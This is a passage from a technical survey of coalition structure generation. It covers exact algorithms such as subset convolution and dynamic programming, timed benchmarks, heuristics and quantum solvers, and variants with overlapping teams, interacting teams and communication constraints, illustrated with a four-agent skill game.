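For every group of agents S, let c(S) be the number of complete pairs inside S. There are c(S)² ordered choices of two complete pairs inside S, where the two pairs may overlap or be the same. The full group contains three complete pairs and gives 9. The four groups of three contain one, two, one and two complete pairs, which gives 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 10. The three complete pairs give 1 each, and all other groups give 0. Adding the results for groups that lack an even number of agents and subtracting the rest gives 9 − 10 + 3 = 2.

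That is the number of ordered choices that include all four agents: {a1,a4} and {a2,a3}, in either order. The contributions of any choice that leaves out an agent cancel. For example, the choice of {a1,a4} and {a2,a4} lies inside both the full group and {a1,a2,a4}, so it contributes 1 − 1 = 0. Two pairs that include all four agents cannot overlap, so every choice that is still counted is a partition.

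With k teams, the square becomes a k-th power. *Algorithmic Applications of Hypergraph and Partition Containers* (2022) uses the same alternating sum to decide whether a network can be coloured with k colours, meaning that it can be partitioned into k groups with no links inside any group. Calculating each c(S) separately takes 3ⁿ steps in total. *Invitation to Algorithmic Uses of Inclusion-Exclusion* (2011) explains that storing the results for smaller groups reduces this to about 2ⁿ but uses more memory.

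To handle values, the method replaces each count with a polynomial in which a coalition worth v contributes zᵛ. Multiplying polynomials adds their exponents, so the exponents in the final sum are the values of partitions. For all pairs in the example, the sum is 2z²² + 2z¹⁶ + 2z⁴, with one term for each way to form two pairs, and the highest exponent, 22, is the best value. A second variable tracks team sizes, so that the method counts only choices whose team sizes add up to n.

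The polynomials get longer as the values grow, so the running time is roughly 2ⁿ × M, where M is the largest value. Even with small values, the method is slow in practice because it packs the polynomials into numbers with hundreds or thousands of digits. Rahwan and colleagues report that its measured time grows like 6ⁿ, which means it takes months for 15 agents, while ODP takes a hundredth of a second.

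Rounding extends the method to large values if a nearly optimal partition is good enough. Let W be the largest coalition value, and round every value down to a multiple of εW/n. In units of εW/n, the rounded values are whole numbers up to n/ε, which is 2,000 for 20 agents and ε = 1%. A partition has at most n teams and loses less than εW/n on each, so it loses less than εW in total. The optimum is at least W, so the best partition under the rounded values is worth at least (1 − ε) times the true optimum.

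In principle, then, an algorithm can come within any fixed percentage of the optimum in about 2ⁿ steps, times a polynomial in n. This is a much stronger guarantee than Service and Adams's. *Approximate Min-Sum Subset Convolution* (Stoian, 2024) applies a similar rounding to the underlying operation, which finds the best split of every group at once. One of the resulting algorithms takes about 2.83ⁿ steps, however large the values are.

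### Below 3ⁿ for arbitrary values

That operation, subset convolution, takes two tables f and g and finds, for every group C, the best f(C′) + g(C \ C′) over all subsets C′ of C. Until 2026, no known algorithm could do this exactly for arbitrary values in fewer than about 3ⁿ steps, and Stoian conjectured that it was impossible. *Truly Sub-3ⁿ Min-Sum Subset Convolution and Join Ordering* (Stoian, 2026) refuted the conjecture in October 2026 with an algorithm developed with the help of GPT-6 Astra. It takes about 2.9997ⁿ steps, or 2.9987ⁿ on average with random choices.

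The new algorithm turns splits into matrix products. Sort the agents into three fixed groups, X, Y and Z, and consider only splits in which

- each agent in X is in one part or the other;
- each agent in Y is in the second part or outside the coalition;
- each agent in Z is in the first part or outside.

The first part then consists of some of Z and some of X, and the second consists of the rest of X and some of Y. The coalition depends only on the choices from Y and Z, so for each pair of those choices the algorithm has to find the best choice from X. This is a min-plus matrix product, which takes two tables A and B and finds the smallest A(i,k) + B(k,j) over all k, for every i and j. Here i is the choice from Z, k the choice from X and j the choice from Y.

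Each way of sorting the agents covers 2ⁿ splits, so covering all 3ⁿ takes at least (3/2)ⁿ sortings. The textbook matrix method gives no speedup. But if a product of two D × D tables takes only D³⁻ᵟ steps, the total falls to about (2 + 2⁻ᵟ)ⁿ.

That same month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, presented an algorithm for the product with a fixed δ above zero. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm, which takes D^2.9995 steps for whole numbers of moderate size. Saha and Ye (2026), in *Simple, Faster (min, +) Matrix Multiplication and APSP*, lowered the exponent to 2.9964. In November, Essayag and Zabokritskiy (2026), in *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights*, reached 2.99298 for arbitrary real numbers. Putting that exponent into Stoian's formula gives about 2.9952ⁿ.

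Stoian applied the result to choosing the order in which to combine database tables, but it also covers coalition structure generation. Let f equal v, with 0 for the empty group. Convolving f with itself gives the best value that each group can earn in at most two teams. Convolving that new function with itself gives the best value for at most four teams, and five convolutions are enough for 20 agents. Changing the sign of every value turns the search for a maximum into one for a minimum.

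The improvement has no practical use so far. A count of 2.9952ⁿ falls to half of 3ⁿ only at about 430 agents, where the table of values alone would have 2⁴³⁰ entries. Stoian's bound also omits a factor that is larger than this saving for any number of agents a computer could handle, and Essayag and Zabokritskiy's algorithm uses its fast routine only on extremely large inputs.

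## Timed tests of exact and approximate search

Counting splits shows only how fast the work grows with the number of agents, so researchers also time their programs on randomly generated problems to see how long they take and how often pruning lets them stop early.

### How researchers generate test problems

A test starts with a value distribution, the random rule that supplies the coalition values. For 20 agents, a program draws a value for each of the 1,048,575 coalitions, and the algorithms being compared then search the same problem. Researchers usually average the results over 50 problems per distribution. Rahwan and colleagues define six common distributions in their 2012 paper on hybrid search. In the table, s is the number of agents in the coalition.

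| Distribution | Value of a coalition of s agents | What it implies about agents |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | any number from 0 to s, equally likely | only team size and luck matter |
| Normal | bell curve around 10s, standard deviation 0.1 | everyone adds about 10 in any team |
| NDCS | bell curve around s, variance s | every partition has the same average and spread |
| Modified Uniform | any number from 0 to 10s, plus a bonus of up to 50 in 20% of cases | a few lucky teams do far better |
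| Modified Normal | as Normal, with the same bonus | agents are alike, but some teams get lucky |
| Agent-based Uniform | sum of members' contributions, each from 0 to twice that agent's average power | some agents are stronger, but none has special partners |

Without the bonus, every partition of the same agents has the same average total, so the best partition is the one whose random values happen to have the highest sum. The bonus adds 5 per team on average, which favours many small teams. Recent tests also use values based on the Exponential, Gamma, Beta, Pascal, Weibull and Zipf distributions, which do not model any particular kind of agent.

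Some of these problems are easy to solve approximately. Under the Normal rule, a partition of 20 agents earns 200 on average. By a standard bound on the maximum of normally distributed variables, the best partition earns less than 204 on average, so a random partition earns about 98% of the optimum. Under the Uniform rule, no partition of 20 agents can earn more than 20, and there are so many ways to split the agents into two teams that at least one almost certainly earns 19.95 or more.

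### Exact search

In *Anytime Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2007), Rahwan solved problems with 27 agents in less than 90 minutes using an early form of IP. The best earlier method, a dynamic program, would have needed about two months. In tests published in 2023, IDP solved problems of that size in just under two hours. IDP skips only some of the older program's splits, so most of the reduction from two months to two hours must come from faster computers and better code.

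SEFAR, presented in 2022, uses a preprocessor to choose which coalition sizes to split and is faster than both IDP and ODP. For the comparison below, Taguelmimt and colleagues switched off SEFAR's pruning by upper bounds, so all three running times depend only on the number of agents.

| Agents | SEFAR (seconds) | IDP (seconds) | ODP (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| 18 | 0.121 | 0.520 | 0.398 |
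| 20 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 22 | 7.9 | 24.7 | 19.8 |

These are elapsed times, and SEFAR runs several processes in parallel. If it uses three processes for 20 agents, as it does for eight, and they take about equally long, it uses about 3 seconds of processor time in total, compared with 2.2 for ODP. SEFAR therefore helps on a machine with idle processors, but not when each processor could be solving a separate problem.

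In theory, each extra agent triples the running time of dynamic programming. The measured times grow more slowly, by a factor of about 2.6 per agent in the table and about 2.9 for IDP between 20 and 27 agents in the 2023 tests. If SEFAR's time tripled with each agent, its 7.9 seconds for 22 agents would become about 14 hours for 30 agents and about a century for 40. Memory would run out before then, because storing the coalition values for 35 agents at eight bytes each would fill the test machine's 256 gigabytes.

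Pruning can shorten these times by an amount that depends on the coalition values. With pruning, SEFAR was faster than the hybrids ODP-IP and BOSS on some of the nine distributions tested and about as fast on others. ODP-IP was faster than SEFAR on Modified Normal and nearly tied with it on Normal. In many cases, SEFAR without pruning was faster than the two hybrids.

An earlier test may explain ODP-IP's strength on Modified Normal. In 2012, Rahwan and colleagues ran IDP-IP, the older hybrid, on 20 agents. IDP took 0.05 seconds to find the best way to divide every group of up to six agents, but giving IP this information made the whole search much slower under Modified Normal, Modified Uniform and NDCS. IP's own pruning evidently worked well on those distributions, and the extra information made it less effective.

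This is because IDP-IP replaced each group's value as a team with the most its members could earn, which raised IP's upper bounds. In the four-agent example, the best group of three earns 11 as a team, but {a1,a2,a4} can earn 13 by splitting. The upper bound for the shape [1,3] therefore rises from 13 to 15, and IP discards fewer partitions. The 2012 version avoids this problem, and it was faster than IDP-IP at its best setting on four of the six distributions and close to it on Normal and Uniform.

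Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, in *Optimal Anytime Coalition Structure Generation Utilizing Compact Solution Space Representation* (2023), tested ELIXIR, a hybrid that runs a search alongside a dynamic program. The search groups all shapes that begin with the same small teams and explores them together, so it builds those teams only once. ELIXIR was faster than ODP-IP and BOSS on six distributions, including Normal and Modified Normal, and about as fast on Gamma, Exponential and Beta. The other algorithms were faster in only three individual comparisons, including Normal with 23 agents.

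ELIXIR's dynamic program, run alone, took 5,612 seconds for 27 agents, while IDP took 7,078. The time saved ranged from 4% with 26 agents to 27% with 24. The researchers used 9,000 random problems to tune one of ELIXIR's settings, so its advantage may be smaller on other kinds of problems.

In their 2025 paper on large problems, Taguelmimt and colleagues count ELIXIR among the fastest exact algorithms, along with ODP-IP and their own 2024 hybrid. They put ODP-IP's limit at 30 to 40 agents.

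Coalition structure generation can also be written as an integer program, with one yes-or-no variable for every coalition and one constraint per agent to ensure that the agent joins exactly one coalition. Rahwan and colleagues report in their 2015 survey that CPLEX, a general-purpose commercial solver, was significantly slower than IDP and IP and ran out of memory at about 20 agents.

### Heuristics for large groups

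For larger groups, researchers use heuristics, which examine a small part of the search space and give no guarantee about the result. Shehory and Kraus proposed an early one, a greedy method that ignores coalitions above a certain size and repeatedly picks the best coalition that does not overlap with those already chosen.

With a size limit of two, the greedy method can end at 16 instead of 22 in the four-agent example, because {a2,a4} ties for the highest value and choosing it leaves only {a1,a3}. If a2 and a4 could also do a task together worth 0.1, their pair would have the highest value outright, and the method would always end at 16.1.

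C-Link, published by Farinelli and colleagues in 2013, starts with each agent alone and repeatedly merges the two teams whose merger raises the total most, until no merger raises it. In the example, merging a2 with a4 gains 7, because they earn 2 each alone, while merging a1 with a4 or a2 with a3 gains 9. C-Link therefore reaches a total of 22. For 1,000 agents it checks at most about 167 million mergers, a modest amount of computing.

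But C-Link can stop too soon when a task needs three skills. If a firefighter, a medic and a stretcher-carrier can rescue someone only as a trio, no pair earns anything, so no first merger raises the total and C-Link leaves all three in separate coalitions. Greedy selection with a size limit of at least three would find the trio at once.

Simulated annealing, which Helena Keinänen applied to the problem in 2009, can move from a better partition to a worse one. It starts from a random partition and repeatedly tries a small change, such as splitting a team, merging two teams or moving one agent. It always accepts an improvement, and accepts a change from total V to a lower total V′ with probability

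e^((V′ − V)/T),

where the temperature T falls at every step.

This helps at the partition worth 16, {a1,a3}, {a2,a4}, where every split, merger or move of one agent lowers the total. A method that accepts only improvements stays there. Moving a2 to the other team lowers the total to 13, and then moving a1 to join a4 raises it to 22. Simulated annealing accepts the first move 37% of the time at T = 3, but about 0.25% of the time at T = 0.5. A method that can also swap two agents gets from 16 to 22 in one step, by exchanging a1 and a2.

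Di Mauro and colleagues included swaps in their version of GRASP, a general technique that builds a partition one agent at a time, then improves it by local search. GRASP chooses each addition at random from the most promising ones and repeats the whole process many times. Rahwan and colleagues judged Di Mauro and colleagues' version the best heuristic of this kind in 2015.

CSG-UCT, published by Wu and Ramchurn in 2020, uses Monte Carlo tree search. It samples the graph of partitions and gradually extends a search tree, favouring branches with good results but also trying neglected ones.

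PICS (Parallel Index-based Search) represents partitions as vectors of numbers and generates new partitions by rearranging the entries. For example, the vector (1, 2, 2, 1) can represent {a1,a4}, {a2,a3}, and rearranging its entries changes who is in each team but not the team sizes. *Parallel Index-Based Search Algorithm for Coalition Structure Generation (Student Abstract)* (Taguelmimt, 2023) describes the method as exact and able to handle hundreds of agents.

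The most recent of these methods is SALDAE, which Taguelmimt and colleagues based on algorithms that plan routes for many robots without collisions. It runs several searches at once. One starts from the full group, one from everyone alone and the rest from random partitions. Each search works as follows:

1. It takes the most valuable partition on its list and generates others by splitting a team or merging two.
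2. It adds the best of these to the list, and sets aside any worth less than 99.5% of the best partition found so far.
3. When it finds a new best partition, it also evaluates the partitions on a route from the old best to the new one.
4. If its list runs empty, it turns to the partitions from those routes, or to the ones it set aside.

When two searches reach the same partition, only one keeps it, so they do not duplicate each other's work.

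The route in step 3 splits the old best partition into single agents and then merges them into the new one. The researchers also tried merging everyone first and then splitting. If the two partitions have i and j teams, splitting first takes 2n − i − j moves and merging first takes i + j − 2. The two counts add up to 2n − 2, so the shorter route never takes more than n − 1 moves.

### How close the heuristics come

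Taguelmimt and colleagues tested SALDAE, PICS and CSG-UCT on problems with 4 to 20 agents, where ODP-IP could find the optimum. They stopped SALDAE when ODP-IP found it. The table shows how often each method found an optimal partition in 2,000 runs per distribution.

| Distribution | SALDAE | PICS | CSG-UCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 100% | 87% | 1% |
| Exponential | 91% | 7% | 5% |
| Uniform | 79% | 8% | 5% |
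| Beta | 74% | 25% | 26% |
| Agent-based Uniform | 28% | 4% | 5% |
| Normal | 26% | 5% | 4% |
| Average of all ten | 66% | 17% | 6% |

SALDAE used 10 processor cores, PICS 20 and CSG-UCT one. In a separate test with a single search on one core, SALDAE still found better partitions than the other two. CSG-UCT ran for only 100 iterations, the number its authors recommend, which may explain part of its low score.

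The low success rates on Normal and Agent-based Uniform matter little in practice, since SALDAE's partitions were worth more than 99% of the optimum even when they were not optimal. But under the Normal rule that Rahwan and colleagues define, a random partition of 20 agents reaches about 98%. The methods differ more on the Exponential distribution, where SALDAE's partitions were worth up to 15% more than those of PICS and up to 28% more than those of CSG-UCT.

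Heuristics are unnecessary for problems this small, because ODP-IP always finds the optimum in the same time. They are useful for hundreds or thousands of agents, where nobody knows the optimum. For those problems, Taguelmimt and colleagues divide the value of each method's best partition by the value of everyone working alone, and then divide that ratio by the highest ratio any method achieved. The value of working alone cancels out, so the score is each method's total as a share of the best total found. If every method compared reaches only half the optimum, each scores 100%.

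With equal time limits, SALDAE and PICS generally did better than CSG-UCT and an earlier code-based method called FACS. SALDAE beat PICS on Gamma, Exponential and Normal values and on two benchmarks for disaster response and electric vehicle allocation. SALDAE and PICS performed about equally on Beta and Uniform values.

In some large tests, even a perfect algorithm could improve only slightly on having every agent work alone. Under the Normal rule with 1,000 agents, agents working alone earn about 10,000 in total, and the average optimum cannot exceed about 10,400, so the average gain is at most about 4%.

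### What random values show about skill games

None of the distributions in these tests involves agents' skills, and random values differ from skill-based ones in ways that affect the algorithms. A random problem has a separate value for every coalition, but a skill game with three skills has at most eight different values, one for each set of skills a team can have. Adding a member never lowers a team's value in a skill game with positive weights, but in a random problem a team's value is little help in predicting its value with one extra member.

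The run times of SEFAR without pruning, IDP and ODP do not depend on coalition values, so these algorithms take the same time on a skill game as on any other game with the same number of agents. Results that depend on pruning may not carry over. Suppose 20 agents face one task worth 1 that some pair can complete but nobody can complete alone, and one of the required skills belongs to only three agents. No partition earns more than 3. But the best coalition of every size from two upwards earns 1, so IP's upper bound for ten pairs is 10. Even after finding a partition worth 3, IP can't rule out any shape with more than three coalitions of two or more members.

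A heuristic that reaches 99% of the optimum on random coalition values could also do much worse on some skill games. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* proves that fast methods come close to the optimum with high probability when coalition values follow a simple random model. But for single-task skill games, no polynomial-time method can always find more than half the optimum unless P = NP.

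Skill games also have faster methods of their own. If 30 agents have three skills between them and are spread as evenly as possible over the seven possible types, the dynamic program that Aziz and de Keijzer use for agent types needs about 335 million comparisons, whereas ODP would need about 3.4 × 10¹³ splits. Testing a general algorithm on such a game would mostly show how much time it loses by ignoring the game's structure. The tests by Tran-Thanh and colleagues with up to 500 agents come closest to a timed test on skills, but they used skill levels and allowed fractions of coalitions.

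A more informative benchmark would use games with many skills and many agent types, since the special methods are slow on such games. It could also vary how many agents have each skill and how many skills each task needs, because both factors affect how hard the problem is.

### Quantum and learned solvers

Most quantum methods turn the problem into a quadratic unconstrained binary optimization (QUBO) problem. The solver sets each variable to 0 or 1 to minimize a sum whose terms each involve at most two variables. A quantum annealer, a type of quantum device, represents this sum as energy and searches for a low-energy state.

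The survey *Quantum Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a method that starts with all agents in one group, uses an annealer to find the best way to split it in two, and repeats this for each part until no split raises the total value. It works on network games, in which a team's value is the sum of the numbers on the links between its members. Researchers have used it to group households that both produce and consume energy. *Demonstrating Quantum Scaling Advantage in Approximate Optimization for Energy Coalition Formation* (2024) reports an advantage on problems with more than 100 agents.

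Network games suit these devices because their values depend only on pairs of agents. The four-agent skill game does not have this form, since weights on links between pairs cannot reproduce its dividend of −9 for {a1,a2,a4}. A QUBO for this game would therefore need additional variables. Repeated splitting is also limited because it can never reunite agents it has separated.

*Quantum computing and artificial intelligence* (2025) described quantum methods for multi-agent systems as only beginning to develop as of May 2025, and recommended work on algorithms that need fewer qubits. *A Quantum-Assisted Agentic Distributed Artificial Intelligence Framework for Deadline-Bounded Orchestration* (2026) applies a QUBO to small local electricity grids. In each time slot, the solver chooses one coalition of equipment to meet demand, which is a simpler problem than dividing all the agents into teams.

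Machine-learning methods have mostly addressed related problems. *QGNN* (2022) trains a graph neural network to assign agents to tasks. Each team's value is the average of its members' scores, so adding a weak member lowers it, which cannot happen in a skill game with positive weights. *Towards Utilitarian Combinatorial Assignment with Deep Neural Networks and Heuristic Algorithms* (2021) combines neural networks with heuristic search on a similar assignment problem and describes its results as preliminary.

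*Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation* (2026) assumes that coalition values are unknown. It estimates which coalitions matter from noisy records of past cooperation, then searches only among those. This can make the search much smaller, but a coalition that the estimate wrongly leaves out cannot appear in the final partition.

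## When a task pays once, teams overlap or teams affect each other

Most of the proofs and tests so far assume that a team's value doesn't depend on what other teams do, that each agent joins exactly one team, and that any group of agents may form a team. Dropping one of these assumptions can make the best arrangement much easier or much harder to find.

### Tasks that pay only once

In the four-agent example, the best partition earns 22 because {a1,a4} and {a2,a3} each complete all three tasks and collect 11. If every task pays only once, no partition can earn more than 11, and {a1,a4}, {a2,a3} and {a2,a4} can each earn that much without the other agents.

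If each task pays only once, there is no need to search for the best partition. Keeping all agents together is always optimal, because the full group can complete every task that any of its parts can. It is more useful to look for a small or cheap team that can do the work alone. This is the set cover problem, in which each agent covers the skills it has.

A standard greedy method repeatedly hires the agent with the lowest cost per missing skill. If the tasks need k skills between them, the total cost is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the minimum. To see why, split each hired agent's cost equally among the skills it adds, and consider an agent in the cheapest team that costs c. While j of this agent's skills are still missing, hiring it would cost c/j per missing skill, so the next skill the greedy method adds costs at most c/j. The shares for all of this agent's skills therefore add up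 to at most c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k). Adding these limits over the cheapest team gives the bound. For 20 skills the factor is about 3.6.

An exact method is also fast when the number of skills, k, is small. It stores the cheapest way to cover each of the 2ᵏ sets of skills in a table and updates the table once per agent. For 20 skills and 1,000 agents, this takes about a billion steps.

### One team for each task

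A team that could do every task may have time for only one. Präntare and Heintz therefore match each team to a specific task in *An Anytime Algorithm for Simultaneous Coalition Structure Generation and Assignment*. The input is a value v(C, t) for every coalition C and task t. The goal is to assign each agent to exactly one task so that the teams' total value is as high as possible. Some tasks may get no agents.

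When each task pays only once, the best total in the example is 9. For instance, {a1,a4} can take the task worth 5 and {a2,a3} the task worth 4. That leaves nobody for the retrieval task, since completing all three tasks would take five agents. The partition {a1,a3}, {a2,a4} also earns 9, although it was 6 below the best total when every team could collect for every task.

With n agents and m tasks there are mⁿ assignments, or 81 in the example. Präntare and Heintz's algorithm adapts IP, the search that sorts partitions by team size:

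1. It lists every way to choose a team size for each task. Four agents and three tasks give 15 such lists.
2. It gives each list an upper bound and an average, as IP does for each shape, but uses separate values for each task.
3. It starts with the lists for which the upper bound plus the average is highest, and discards any list whose upper bound is below the best total found so far.
4. Within a list, it uses branch and bound, placing one agent at a time.

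In the example, the list that sends two agents to each of the tasks worth 5 and 4 has an upper bound of 9. No other list has an upper bound above 7, so the search checks at most six of the 81 assignments.

Präntare and Heintz compared the algorithm with the commercial solver CPLEX, using the Uniform, Normal and NDCS rules to draw a separate random value for every pair of team and task. They averaged results over 50 problems and ran each program on one processor thread. With eight tasks, their algorithm was faster by many orders of magnitude on almost all problems, and CPLEX struggled above 16 agents. The exception was NDCS values with 16 agents and 8 to 12 tasks. A likely reason is the number of size lists. With 16 agents, there are 17 lists for two tasks, 245,157 for eight and about 13 million for twelve.

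The algorithm also finds good solutions before it finishes. For 12 agents and eight tasks with NDCS values, it reached nearly 90% of the optimum after about a third of a second and often 99% after one second. Finding the optimum took about three seconds on average.

Präntare and Heintz then tested the algorithm in *Europa Universalis 4*, a commercial strategy game in which computer-controlled countries send armies to regions. The game's supply limits can make a larger army group worth less than a smaller one. Across 13,922 problems from three simulated sessions, the algorithm always found the optimum within one frame, about 0.05 seconds. On average it took 0.24% of the time the developers' method took, and its solutions scored 565% higher. The developers' value function produced these scores, so the test does not show how many more wars the computer players would win. The problems were also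 small, with at most eight armies. A dynamic program that adds one region at a time and stores the best total for every group of armies would need only about 200,000 steps for eight armies and 30 regions.

Larger groups are easier to handle when many agents are alike. Rahwan and colleagues report that modeling the assignment of agent types to tasks as a network flow gives approximate solutions for 5,000 agents and 100 tasks in seconds.

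### Agents who serve several teams

Sending each agent to only one task wastes any time it has left over. If a2 could work on two tasks at once, {a1,a3} could do the task worth 5, {a2,a4} could do the task worth 4, and a2 could also do the retrieval task, raising the total from 9 to 11.

*Task Allocation via Coalition Formation Among Autonomous Agents* (Shehory and Kraus, 1995) gave an early method for allocating tasks to teams. Their longer paper, *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* (1998), covers separate teams, overlapping teams and tasks that agents must complete in a certain order. The agents share the calculations instead of relying on a central planner. At each step, the greedy method forms the team of at most k members with the lowest cost per member.

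The guarantee follows from the set cover argument, with agents in place of skills and teams in place of agents. If every agent must belong to at least one team and teams have at most k agents, the greedy arrangement costs at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the minimum, or about 1.83 times when k is 3. This bound does not carry over to profit. If the work pays 10 and the cheapest arrangement costs 8, the greedy arrangement could cost up to 14.7 and lose money.

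*Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues, 2014) lets agents divide their effort among teams in any proportion. Each agent has one unit of a resource such as time or money, and a team's value depends on how much each member contributes. The paper applies the model to software that splits its processing power among several tasks and to computations that run on several servers. The model therefore suits software agents better than one that limits each agent to a single team.

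Threshold task games are a compact way to describe games with overlapping teams. Agents can split their effort among teams, and a team completes a task if the effort its members give it reaches the task's threshold. Suppose three agents each have two units of effort, and a repeatable task needs three units and pays 1. If teams cannot overlap, the agents can earn only 1, because the task takes at least two agents and the third cannot complete it alone. If one agent puts one unit into a team with each of the other two, both pairs reach the threshold and the total is 2.

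This problem is much easier when agents can split their effort, because their effort then acts as a single pool. With one kind of task, the best total is the size of the pool divided by the threshold, rounded down. If agents cannot split their effort, the problem is NP-hard, as it is for weighted voting games. With several kinds of task, choosing which tasks to fit into the pool is a knapsack problem, which a computer can solve quickly when the amounts are moderate. For several resources, the running time of Habib and colleagues' knapsack methods does not depend on the number of agents.

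Pooling fails when it matters who contributes. In *Overlapping Coalition Formation Games*, Zick, Chalkiadakis and Elkind (2012) give each agent a whole number of units to distribute among teams. For example, a program that can run three copies of itself, each on one task, would have three units. They prove that finding the best arrangement is NP-complete even if no team has more than two members and no agent has more than three units.

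Their proof starts from exact cover by 3-sets. Given 3q elements and t sets of three elements each, this problem asks whether some q of the sets contain every element exactly once. The game is as follows:

- Each element is an agent with one unit.
- Each set is an agent with three units, which earns 5 if it spends them all working alone.
- A set and one of its elements earn 2 together if each contributes one unit.

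A set agent earns 6 with all three of its elements and at most 5 otherwise. The elements can complete at most q sets, so the total reaches 5t + q if and only if the sets include an exact cover.

If each agent could join only one pair, a fast matching algorithm would find the best arrangement. Overlap therefore makes this problem harder, although it made the threshold problem easier. Zick and colleagues also give efficient algorithms for teams of at most two when the network of pairs that can earn something together is a tree. Many of these results extend to larger teams if the network has low tree-width.

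Overlap also complicates the question of who would leave. Chalkiadakis and colleagues describe two construction companies that are building a university campus and a hospital together. If one company withdraws from the campus, its partner might retaliate by removing it from the hospital project. They study three possible responses to agents who leave:

- They receive nothing from any team they still share with others.
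- They keep their pay from teams to which no leaver has reduced its contribution.
- They may reduce their contribution to a team and keep whatever remains after the other members receive as much as before.

Under quite general conditions, an arrangement that is stable under the first response has the highest possible total value. The third response is the most generous, so an arrangement that is stable under it is also stable under the other two. In an ordinary game, a group can decide whether to leave by comparing v(C) with its current total payoff. When teams overlap, the response can depend on exactly which contributions the group withdraws, so calculating the most a group could gain can be intractable even with two agents, as Zick and colleagues prove.

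*Solving Overlapping Coalition Structure Generation in Task-Based Settings* combines overlapping teams with tasks that pay once. Agents have limited resources and take on only tasks that interest them. No two teams may take on the same task.

### Teams that help or hurt each other

When a task pays only once, a team's earnings can depend on the other teams. Suppose teams able to complete the same task split its pay equally. The pair {a1,a4} earns 10 if a2 and a3 work alone, because it splits only the pay for the retrieval task, with a2. If a2 and a3 team up, they can complete every task, and {a1,a4} earns 5.5.

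In a partition function game, which William Lucas and Robert Thrall introduced in 1963, a coalition's value can depend on how the other agents are grouped. The function w(C, P) gives the value of coalition C when the agents have formed partition P. *Computational Coalition Formation*, by Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings, gives the example of a market in which the price a team can charge depends on its competitors. Describing the game takes 37 values for four agents and 562,595 for ten, compared with 15 and 1,023 if each coalition has only one value.

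In an ordinary game, {a1,a4} has the same value in every partition, so an algorithm that has evaluated it in {a1,a4}, {a2,a3} can reuse that value. In a partition function game, {a1,a4} could have any other value when a2 and a3 work separately. To be sure of finding the best partition, an algorithm has to check all 15, because the last one could be worth more than all the others.

Rahwan and colleagues describe two cases in which a partial search guarantees a solution within a known fraction of the optimum, provided that no coalition has a negative value. In the first, merging two teams never hurts any other team. For example, when a group of countries agrees to cut pollution, other countries benefit too. A coalition then earns the most when all outsiders form one team, so the algorithm has to search the full group and every division into two teams. The best of these is worth at least 1/n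 of the optimum, where n is the number of agents. Sandholm and colleagues give the same guarantee for games in which teams don't affect each other.

In the second case, merging two teams never helps any other team, as when firms form a cartel against their rivals or larger teams use up a shared resource. A coalition then earns the most when every outsider works alone, so the algorithm has to search every partition with at most one team of two or more agents. There are 2ⁿ − n such partitions, or 1,048,556 for 20 agents (the survey's formula gives one more). Because they include the partition in which everyone works alone, the guarantee improves to about 2/n of the optimum, as in ordinary games. For 20 agents, the best partition searched is worth at least a tenth of the optimum.

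Shared pay does not always fit either case. If three teams can all do a task, merging two of them raises the third team's share from a third to a half. Bikramjit Banerjee and Landon Kraemer studied games with both kinds of effect. They assume that a merger hurts a third team if that team shares an agent type with the merging teams, and does not hurt it otherwise.

Payment is also harder to define when teams affect each other. The Shapley value averages what an agent adds to a team, but that amount now depends on where the agent would be if it had not joined. Researchers have therefore proposed several versions of the value. *Complexity of Computing the Shapley Value in Partition Function Form Games* (Skibski, 2023) studies five of them for games described by a list of rules, where each rule adds an amount when certain agents are together or apart. Two of the five can be computed in polynomial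 time for one such format, but only one can for a more concise format.

### Limits on who may work together

Rules about which teams may form can lower the best total. If a1 and a4 refuse to work together in the original example, the best partition is {a1,a3}, {a2,a4}, worth 16 instead of 22. Rahwan and colleagues describe a general format for such rules, with lists of allowed team sizes, forbidden groups and desirable groups. A team may form if its size is allowed and it contains no forbidden group and at least one desirable group, which could be a single supervisor.

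Their algorithm picks an agent and divides the teams into those that include it and those that do not. This simplifies the rules on each side, and the algorithm repeats the process until it can list the allowed teams directly. It then uses branch and bound to combine them into partitions. It solved random problems with 30 agents and 1,000 rules in a few seconds, orders of magnitude faster than integer programming, but Rahwan and colleagues doubt that it could handle more than tens of agents.

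In a skill game with positive weights, a team never needs more members than there are skills, so limiting teams to that size does not change the best total. With three skills and 30 agents, a limit of three members reduces the number of possible teams from more than a billion to 4,525.

A communication graph, which links agents who can talk to or trust each other, can also limit which teams form. A team may form only if its links connect all its members without going through outsiders. Roger Myerson introduced games of this kind in 1977. One application is ridesharing among friends.

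In skill games, agents need links to others who have the skills they lack. If only agents who share a skill can communicate, the links in the example form the path a1–a2–a4–a3. Neither {a1,a4} nor {a2,a3} can then form, and the best total falls from 22 to 11.

For such games, one algorithm adapts IDP, the dynamic program that skips unnecessary splits, to consider only connected teams. Another, by Filippo Bistaffa and his co-authors, starts with each agent alone and merges two linked teams at a time. After exploring a merger, it forbids that merger in the remaining branches so it never visits the same partition twice. It can also prune the search if a team's value is the sum of a part that merging never lowers, such as joint output, and a part that merging never raises, such as a coordination penalty for each pair of members. The upper bound for a branch is the first part's total after all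 permitted mergers plus the second part's total before any of them. The algorithm solved problems with 60 agents in seconds.

The search can be hard even when the graph is sparse. If 20 agents communicate along a line, only 210 teams can form, and a dynamic program finds the best partition almost instantly. If 19 agents each communicate only with one central agent, the graph has 19 links, the same number as the line, but any team that includes the central agent can form. There are 524,288 such teams, and if their values follow no pattern, an algorithm has to check all of them.

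Thomas Voice and his co-authors showed that if no agent changes what an unlinked agent adds to any team, some optimal partition consists entirely of connected teams, even if the agents are free to form others. Under the same condition, for sparse graphs whose tree-width stays below a fixed limit, the time needed to find an optimal partition grows in proportion to the number of agents.

Skill games often fail this condition unless the graph has many links. A coder adds less to a team that already has a coder, and can add more to a team that has a verifier. One task that needs both skills can therefore require links among all the coders and verifiers, so the method is fast only if few agents have the skills that each task needs.

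## Estimating what agents and teams are worth

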